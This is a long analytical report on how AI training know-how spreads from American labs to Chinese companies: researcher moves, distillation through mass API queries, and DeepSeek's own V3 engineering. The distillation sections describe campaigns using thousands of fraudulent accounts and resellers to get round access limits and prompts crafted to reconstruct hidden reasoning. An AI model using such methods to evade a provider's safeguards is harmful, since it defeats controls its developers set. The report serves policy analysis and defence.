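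The threat of a lawsuit still has some effect. SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues of job-hopping in the semiconductor industry. They found that a company's reputation for suing can stop former employees from using its knowledge elsewhere, particularly if the new employer is too small to pay for a legal fight. The threat would not deter Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, and an American judgment is hard to enforce against someone who lives in Shenzhen.

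People can also share secrets without changing jobs. Von Hippel (1988) found in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers in at least one industry were almost uniformly willing to give proprietary know-how to colleagues at competing firms, whom they had met at conferences and elsewhere. American labs may gain as well as lose from this sharing. Pedraza-Fariña (2017) argues in *Spill Your (Trade) Secrets* that new ideas in complex, fast-moving fields come from informal networks that cut across firms, so a stricter law might slow the leaders down.

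The public gains little when researchers change employers or countries. A former OpenAI researcher may lawfully use general skills to build models for Tencent, but anyone who published OpenAI's training recipe would be disclosing a trade secret.

### A sentence or months of practice

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In April 2026 she testified that an algorithmic secret is often only a few sentences long, perhaps just one, and that such secrets frequently move between companies and countries in the heads of researchers who change jobs (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

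A rival can learn from a sentence of that kind which idea worked, but not how to make it work on thousands of chips, for example what to do when the model's error suddenly rises three weeks into a training run. People learn that by doing it, and few have had the chance. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a September 2026 article on the contest for AI staff, quotes a Chinese headhunter who estimated that about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run. (Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) One full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, so someone who already knows which experiments fail is worth a very high salary.

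Technical details can leak before anyone changes jobs. According to Wallstreetcn, they leak most often in job interviews, because candidates describe how their current team works. The interviewing company gets a candidate's practical skill only if it hires them.

Rivals will pay for researchers' skill even when they can already read much of what those researchers know. DeepSeek publishes its methods in unusual detail and releases its weights, but competitors still hire its staff. Wan (万, 2026) reports in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* that the phone maker Xiaomi hired Luo Fuli, a main contributor to DeepSeek's V3 model, for around ten million yuan ($1.4 million) a year. Guo Daya, a lead author of the paper on its R1 model, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for a rumoured package of nearly ten times that. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called keeping his team together the company's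 biggest risk.

The most specific accounts of training recipes moving with people also concern moves within China. Wallstreetcn credits Zhou Chang, whom ByteDance hired from Alibaba in 2024, with a rapid advance that became the basis of Seedance, ByteDance's popular video model. It also names a researcher who moved from Zhipu to Moonshot AI and worked there on training coding agents, Zhipu's speciality. In both cases, the evidence is that a company improved at something after hiring an expert in it, which could be because the expert brought secrets or because the expert was good at the job.

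### How many researchers move to China

Most Chinese AI researchers who reach the United States stay there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* describes a similar pattern through 2018, when nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed at least five years.

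A stay rate of about 90 percent is very good for keeping talent but less good for keeping secrets, because one departure can be enough. Suppose 50 people at a lab know a secret. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites an estimate that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, which would make 19 of the 50. If one in ten such people moves to China over six years, at a steady rate and independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 19 has moved within two years is:

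1 − 0.9^(19 × 2/6) ≈ 49 percent

Many of those who move will keep their old employer's secrets, and some will take jobs where the secrets are of no use. Five of the ten who returned in the study became university professors. The study sampled people who published in 2019, many of them academics, so it may not represent staff at today's secretive labs well. But the calculation does show that a lab can retain nearly all its researchers and still lose a secret.

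The few who go back can also matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best open-weight ones. He brought back mostly published science and the ability to do more of it, and a lab's secrecy could not have kept either in the United States.

Fewer Chinese researchers may be coming to the United States. Between NeurIPS 2019 and NeurIPS 2022, the share of sampled authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) also describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China, so the figure of 87 may already be out of date.

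### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

If hiring from American labs explained China's progress, DeepSeek should employ many people who used to work at them. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a Hoover Institution study, traces the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. It uses OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, which had affiliations for 201 of them.

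| | Authors | Share of the 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 | 55 percent |
| At a US institution at some time | 49 | 24 percent |
| At a US institution for five years or more | 9 | 4 percent |
| At a US institution in 2025 | 15 | 7 percent |

Of the 49 with American experience, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. The list of their American institutions is mostly universities. It includes Google once and does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

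A June 2026 Hoover Institution update added two later papers, bringing the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had been only at Chinese institutions, and 80 authors had American experience. The share trained entirely in China therefore barely changed as the company grew.

Zegart and Johnston emphasise that American institutions trained people who then went home, and call this a one-way transfer of knowledge. Researchers with foreign experience seem more central to the company. Among the 31 authors who worked on all five original papers, half of those with known affiliations had spent time abroad. But a year at an American university gives a researcher little access to what OpenAI or Google keeps secret.

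The data also contain some probable errors. The American institutions include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and a charity for infants, which suggests that some of the catalogue's records belong to other people with the same names as DeepSeek's authors. Zegart and Johnston list Liang Wenfeng among the people who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied in Hangzhou and made his career in China. They also list Bingxuan Wang among those who stayed in the United States, but Wan reports that a core DeepSeek author of that name left for Tencent. Such errors tend to add foreign affiliations, so the share who never left China is probably higher than 55 percent.

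The data could also err in the other direction. OpenAlex draws on published papers, so it might not show that someone worked at a secretive lab for two years if they published nothing there. The percentages can't rule out that one well-informed person told DeepSeek something important. But DeepSeek clearly did not need a large staff from American labs to build its models.

### Moves from American labs to Tencent and ByteDance

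Other Chinese companies have hired directly from the leading American labs. On 17 December 2025, Tencent named Vinces Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist and put him in charge of its departments for language models and AI infrastructure, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). At OpenAI he had led the development of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

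Tencent released its first flagship model under Yao, Hy3 preview, in April 2026. OODA Loop's *Tencent unveils first flagship AI model with former OpenAI researcher at helm* reports that the company described the model as level with the top Chinese models but still behind OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. Hiring Yao may have helped Tencent catch up with its Chinese competitors, but it did not bring the company level with OpenAI, his former employer, within four months.

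Even the improvement is hard to attribute to Yao, because Tencent was hiring heavily in China as well. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI team, Seed, within a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

In July 2026 a second former OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, joined Tencent to work on models that handle images as well as text, according to a source quoted in *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* (Yicai Global). He had previously worked at DeepMind. Cheng, in *Tencent's Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*, reports that Tian will take over this work at Tencent from Han Hu, who has reportedly resigned. It is too early to say what the move has produced.

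ByteDance hired its head of AI, Wu Yonghui, from Google in 2025. According to Wallstreetcn, ByteDance's founder spent eight months persuading him to join. But the same article credits the researcher ByteDance had hired from Alibaba with laying the foundation for Seedance.

There is no public evidence that Yao, Tian or Wu passed a specific secret to his new employer. If one of them had done so in conversation, there would probably be no record of it. Investigators could find Ding's uploads in Google's logs, but a researcher who steers a team away from a method that failed at the last job leaves no such trace. These cases show that Chinese companies can recruit people who know American methods, but not which methods the companies obtained or how much sooner they obtained them than they otherwise would have.

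### China's limits on travel

The Chinese government evidently believes that people take know-how with them when they leave. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long placed such limits on academics and managers of state-owned companies, but Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) noted that focusing on AI and including private firms were new. The government had also barred the co-founders of Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, from leaving China, and had demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the company.

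Under broader rules that took effect on 15 September, Chinese citizens who break technology import and export regulations can face an exit ban if officials judge that they endanger the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later, Huang (黃, 2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives also needed permission, even for short trips. It is unclear how many families this affects.

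These limits may also reduce what China learns. Engineers who can't attend foreign conferences can't pick up the informal know-how that von Hippel described. A Chinese researcher in California with an offer from Tencent also has to consider whether the Chinese government would let the whole family leave again. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

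### How fast secrets leaked before AI

The usual baseline for the speed of such leaks is a 1985 survey by the economist Edwin Mansfield. It covered 100 American firms that did a lot of research, across 13 manufacturing industries. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail how the product or process worked within about a year of its development. Training details most resemble this second kind of information.

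Mansfield's one-year figure covers all routes combined, including hiring, gossip, suppliers and taking products apart. If four equally fast and independent routes together took 12 months on average, each alone would take an average of 48 months. In the earlier example each route took 12 months, so AI secrets leaked four times as fast as industrial secrets did in the 1980s.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations and found longer delays between firms, typically 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a citation appears only after the second firm has done its own work and published it, so this method overstates how long the firm took to learn of the idea.

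Nobody appears to have repeated Mansfield's survey for AI developers. Secrets probably leak faster among American labs, because the labs are close together, often hire from one another and cannot use non-competes. Leaks to China may take longer, since fewer people move there. Manufacturers in the 1980s could also buy a rival's product and take it apart, whereas customers who use an AI model over the internet see only its answers.

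Even if AI secrets leak faster, a month of secrecy may be worth more than it was in the industries Mansfield studied. AI methods improve so quickly that a rival learning one a year late is well behind, whereas a chemical company with a year-old process was probably still close to the state of the art.

### What excluding foreign-born staff would cost

A lab could try to close this route by refusing to employ people from China. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, excluding all 100 researchers in 2019 would have prevented ten moves from American to Chinese institutions, but it would also have excluded the 87 people who stayed. Many of those excluded would presumably have gone to work in China, taking their skills with them.

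The United States has made this mistake before. In 1950 it accused Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of being a communist, and held him under partial house arrest for five years. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. More recently, prosecutors brought high-profile cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government.

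The case for vetting the few people who work on the most sensitive projects, whatever their nationality, is stronger. A foreign government can offer anyone a bribe, and it can pressure staff whose relatives live within its reach. Toner told senators that companies need "a scalpel", the ability to identify individuals who should not have access to particular secrets, and not "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". She said state employment law may discourage the intensive vetting and monitoring this would take, and asked Congress to consider removing such barriers.

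Vetting can catch a spy or someone under pressure, but it does little about a loyal employee who later accepts a better job elsewhere. A lab can delay that kind of transfer by limiting how many people know each secret, or by paying those people enough to stay.

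## Distillation from a rival's model

In distillation, a rival trains its own model on answers from the leading lab's model. This requires only a customer account, whereas theft and hiring both depend on reaching someone or something inside the lab.

### How one model learns from another

To distil a rival's model, a company needs a pretrained model of its own, called the student. The rival's stronger model is called the teacher. The company writes prompts for tasks it wants the student to do better, such as repairing software, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. It filters out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works, and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

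The training software splits each answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The student has to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum over the tokens of the answer:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigned to the token the teacher wrote. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if p is 50 percent and 0.11 if p is 90 percent. After training on many thousands of examples, the student tends to answer new prompts much as the teacher would.

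Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner, and the big American companies now use it routinely to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A company distilling its own model can also copy the probabilities that the teacher gave to the tokens it did not choose. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, points out that an outsider has only the text. Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of that text. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) tries to improve a method that needs only the teacher's output. The student writes its own answers, and a second model learns to tell them from the teacher's and rewards the student for answers that resemble the teacher's.

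The rival doesn't need to know the teacher's architecture, size, training data or training method, so OpenAI's silence about these details of GPT-4 did nothing to stop anyone from distilling it. The rival doesn't learn those details either, with minor exceptions. *DistillGuard* describes 2024 work in which researchers used carefully chosen queries to recover one internal layer of some commercial language models, and Toner notes that distillation may let a company recreate part of a competitor's training data.

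Distillation mainly lets a rival do without the secret training details rather than learn them. The rival can start once the developer puts a model on sale, and publishing or withholding the details does not change that date.

### What American companies allege

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In a letter to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, as Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) reported in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' answers automatically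 and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. That month, Google also disclosed an attack on its Gemini model involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed account, dated 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In a 10 June letter to two senators, it accused Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Freifeld (2026) revealed the letter in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

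| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What it reportedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer-operating agents, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

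DeepSeek, the company most often accused of distillation, accounts for less than 1 percent of the February total. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, no more than one busy programmer might send. This helps explain why such traffic is hard to spot.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and mixed them with those of ordinary customers, so banning one account achieved little. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the company, and data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

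These details are specific enough to be credible, but they all come from Anthropic, which sells the product and campaigns for tighter chip controls. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank that shares Anthropic's concern, describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The counts also do not show what a company did with the answers, and some of the accounts may have belonged to engineers who only wanted help with their code.

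Watermarks, faint statistical patterns that a developer can add to its model's text, may provide better evidence. *Watermark Basins* (2026) cites research showing that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of the pattern, and proposes a test for distilled models that only requires querying the suspected model. But earlier work found that inserted watermarks do not always survive copying.

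The White House took up the companies' complaint on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He also wrote that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

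### The government's advisory and its dates

The strongest accusation came on 8 September 2026, when three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their AI development. It says the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

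For DeepSeek, the advisory lists 12 American models that the company allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. Comparing that list with public release dates shows a problem:

| Date | American models on the list | DeepSeek releases |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
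| March 2025 | | V3 update |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | R1 update |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2, experimental version |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

DeepSeek could not have trained the original V3 or R1 on Claude 3.7, GPT-5 or most of the other models on the list, because those models did not exist yet. The claim can be true only of later versions. It still doesn't fit R1, whose last update came out in May 2025, before Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of those four also came out after "mid-2025", the advisory's end date for the campaign.

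Of the 12 models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were on sale before R1 came out. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while R1 solved 79.8 percent. A model cannot get that far ahead of another by copying its answers, so none of these models can explain the performance that made R1 famous. OpenAI's o1, which was about as good as R1 at these problems, is not on the list.

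The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But that figure is for the original V3, so the objection can apply only to data distilled from the few models available in 2024.

The list for Moonshot includes other odd entries, such as GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, and GPT-3, which was several years out of date by the time of the alleged campaign. The agencies may have listed every American model that a company's accounts called, whether or not its output mattered. The dates are at least consistent with the claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was available before 12 June 2026, when new government restrictions led Anthropic to disable access worldwide, and K3 came out on 16 July.

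The campaigns may still have happened. The agencies may be using "R1 and V3" loosely for everything DeepSeek built on those models, and they presumably have evidence that they can't publish. But the advisory doesn't prove that DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025 came from distillation, because its list mostly concerns later models.

### What DeepSeek and the Chinese government reply

DeepSeek partly denies the accusations in its paper. It says it pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, and did not deliberately add OpenAI's output in the last phase of pretraining. It concedes that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. The statement does not mention Claude and covers only pretraining, whereas the accusations mostly concern later training.

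If DeepSeek's account is right, some distillation happens without the developer querying the rival's model, so banning accounts can't prevent it. Customers post the model's answers online, and other developers train on them when they collect text from the web.

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's letter. China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the American accusations in July, after US officials had threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models appear after American ones, implying that there would be no time to distil. This argument is weak if Anthropic is right that MiniMax switched to a new model within a day and that Alibaba collected 28.8 million exchanges in a month and a half.

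China's commerce ministry answered the September US advisory within a day. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) denies any factual or legal basis for the allegations while also calling distillation a common practice, and it threatens countermeasures. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

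It also accused Washington of double standards, because American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. They have, but the leading Chinese developers release weights for others to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to build competing models from their output. That difference affects who is in the wrong but not whether secrecy works, since a student model learns just as much from answers that its owner had no right to collect.

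### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

The advisory cites "the sheer scale" of the campaigns as evidence that distillation must be the core of these companies' strategy. But the three companies' sixteen million exchanges contain little text by the standards of AI training. If we assume 2,000 tokens per exchange, they come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reports using to pretrain V3. DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges come to 300 million tokens, or 0.002 percent.

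An exchange can be much longer than 2,000 tokens if an agent reads through a program. At 20,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges would come to about 2 percent. Adding Alibaba's campaign at 2,000 tokens per exchange gives roughly 90 billion tokens, or 0.6 percent. By any of these estimates, the companies must have got nearly all their pretraining text elsewhere.

Even a small amount of text from a rival's model can matter a great deal, because companies use it in post-training, the shorter phase after pretraining. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and the ability to continue almost any text, good or bad. In post-training, the developer teaches it which of the many things it could write are useful. That takes far fewer examples, but they have to be good, and some kinds are rare on the web. People publish finished proofs and working programs, but they seldom write down the false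 starts and checks that led to them, or record every step of a long job on a computer. A strong model will write out these examples on request.

They are also cheap. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens cost $480,000. That is less than half of what RAND's level 3 attackers might spend on one operation, and about 0.5% of the $100 million job offer that Aschenbrenner imagined.

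### What distillation transfers

The first well-known experiments suggested that a student model learned little of substance from a rival's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. The students picked up its style and followed instructions better, but hardly improved in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses because the answers sounded right. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by pretraining a powerful base model, but that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy the behaviour of the company's model.

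Chinese companies now have strong base models, and this makes the second conclusion more relevant than the first. DeepSeek's paper contains a direct test of what distillation adds to one. Its researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, and trained it in two ways. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward for each correct answer. The other copy simply learned to imitate 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had generated with R1. These are the percentages of problems that each version solved, with R1 itself for comparison:

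| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model beat the model trained by reinforcement learning on every test, closing between 43 and 78 percent of the gap between that model and R1, which has 20 times as many parameters. Distillation used a twentieth as many examples as Anthropic says the three Chinese companies took from Claude.

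The reason is that a model learns little from failure. In the version of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek describes for R1, the model tries each problem 16 times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Suppose a small model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6 percent, so most of the computing time is wasted. With a worked solution from the teacher, the student can learn from every token.

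But this experiment tested distillation under ideal conditions. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use the full text of its reasoning, which customers of OpenAI and Anthropic do not get. The student also scored below its teacher on every test. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond present limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A company that only distils would always have to wait for someone else to build a better model.

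Small student models also learn some skills much better than others. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model of just 1.5 billion parameters, which then solved 28.9 percent of the AIME problems, three times as many as GPT-4o. But it scored only 33.8 percent on the graduate-level science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9 percent. A small model can learn to work carefully through a calculation but can't hold a large store of facts.

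*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that distillation reliably made student models more accurate by teaching them good patterns of reasoning. But it enabled them to solve problems they previously couldn't only when the teacher's answers also contained knowledge they lacked.

Two models can also give similar answers and still behave differently. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) tested this by asking a language model to judge which of two answers came from the teacher. Training the student on answers from a Qwen-family teacher roughly halved the judge's advantage in spotting the teacher, from 0.158 to 0.081. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so a company willing to spend more would probably match the teacher more closely.

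### Whether distillation is the core of China's strategy

Toner told the Senate in April that distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit, but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American companies so quickly. It lets them speed up or skip some phases of training, but it cannot copy a whole model. She considers several other factors at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese engineers. She spoke before the Alibaba letter and the advisory, and relied on public information.

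The advisory is later and may rest on secret intelligence, but the agencies' published reasoning does not support the word "core". They argue from the scale of the campaigns, which is modest compared with pretraining. Just Security, which favours sanctions, still says outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign improved a model. SCSP likewise warns that the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models does not prove that distillation was the cause.

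The experiments support a position between the two. Distillation can't supply a base model, but it can replace some of the most expensive work that comes after a company has one. It probably matters most for coding and tool use, which were the main targets of every campaign except DeepSeek's.

A crackdown on distillation in the autumn of 2026 offers a rough test. If the technique matters as much as the agencies believe, blocking it should slow the Chinese companies down. Stronger safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic are delaying major releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). But Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres at about the same time. Moonshot expects to go 12 months or more between major releases, up from six, if it loses that computing power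 entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Because the two measures overlap, nobody can yet say how much of the delay comes from the blocks on distillation.

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) noted that distillation could weaken the chip controls, because developers short of computing power can use capabilities that an American company has already paid to develop. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

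### Hidden reasoning and what it costs researchers

Hiding a model's reasoning does hinder distillation. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this text is the most valuable part of the output for training a student model because it contains the false starts and checks as well as the result. When OpenAI released o1, the first leading model of this kind, in September 2024, it showed customers only a summary of the reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one reason.

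OpenAI hid part of the model's output rather than a training detail, which is why hiding it works where silence about architecture or data does not. But it works only partly. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. A reconstruction may differ from what the model originally wrote, but a student model can learn from any chain of reasoning that reaches the right answer.

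*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic added two further protections in October 2026. Customers can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation in ways that help them extract a model's reasoning, and the company has separated its models more strictly from one another.

Outside researchers lose access to the same text. Someone who wants to know whether a model recognised a safety test as a test, or considered cheating on it, would look at the reasoning first. Researchers also edit what a model said earlier in a conversation to see how it then behaves. They can still study models such as R1, which show their reasoning in full, but the findings may not hold for Claude or GPT-6. They could also distil a closed model into an open student and examine that, which *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* mentions as a benefit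 of the technique. But a judge can still tell student from teacher, so a researcher could not be sure that the two share the behaviour in question.

Other defences also affect researchers. Anthropic looks for very large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow skill, and a researcher measuring how often a model gives dangerous advice sends very similar prompts. The company has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because distillers often posed as such users. It says it doesn't want its countermeasures to affect legitimate customers, but Toner expects attempts to curb distillation to flag legitimate use too.

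The three agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A researcher whom the filter flagged by mistake could then unknowingly publish findings based on answers that the developer had deliberately made worse. The Chinese companies are better prepared because, according to the advisory, they already check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

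## Independent rediscovery by DeepSeek and others

A rival that cannot steal a secret, hire someone who knows it or distil the model may still work the secret out. DeepSeek is the best-documented case because it publishes so much about its methods. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model that was cheap to train, in late December 2024, and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek built V3 using published research and some ideas of its own. R1 is a better test of whether secrecy works, because OpenAI had released a reasoning model four months earlier but withheld the method.

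### How DeepSeek made V3 cheap to train

A standard language model uses all its parameters to process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about one in 18, for any given token. This design is called a mixture of experts. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router scores how well each one suits the token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains that the router activates only 8 of the 256. The layer then adds up the outputs of those 8.

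The design works poorly if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle and those experts learn little. Earlier developers added a penalty for uneven traffic, but a strong penalty makes the model worse because it competes with the goal of predicting text. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on giving each expert a small bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

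DeepSeek also reduced the memory the model needs. To write its next token, a model refers back to the earlier ones, and it stores a list of numbers about each of them to avoid processing the whole text again. In a standard model of V3's dimensions, that list would hold 32,768 numbers in each of 61 layers. DeepSeek compressed it to 576 per layer. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens takes 7 gigabytes instead of 400, and the chips DeepSeek used have 80 gigabytes each. The saving comes mostly when the model answers questions, but it also helped with R1, whose training consisted largely of writing long answers.

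The third saving came from doing most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. They take up half as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones, and the chips can multiply them up to twice as fast. But DeepSeek's 8-bit format has only eight values between 1 and 2, and the resulting rounding errors could ruin a model over trillions of tokens. DeepSeek limited these errors by rescaling the numbers in small blocks, so that one very large number could distort only its own block, and by keeping the most sensitive steps in higher precision.

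In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company credits other researchers with part of this and claims the rest:

| Technique | Earlier work by others | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google researchers, from 2017 | Smaller, more numerous experts; balancing by bonus |
| Compressed attention memory | The standard Transformer | The compression method, published with its V2 model in May 2024 |
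| 8-bit training | Several groups | First published use on a very large model |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Meta researchers, 2024 | A version adapted to V3 |

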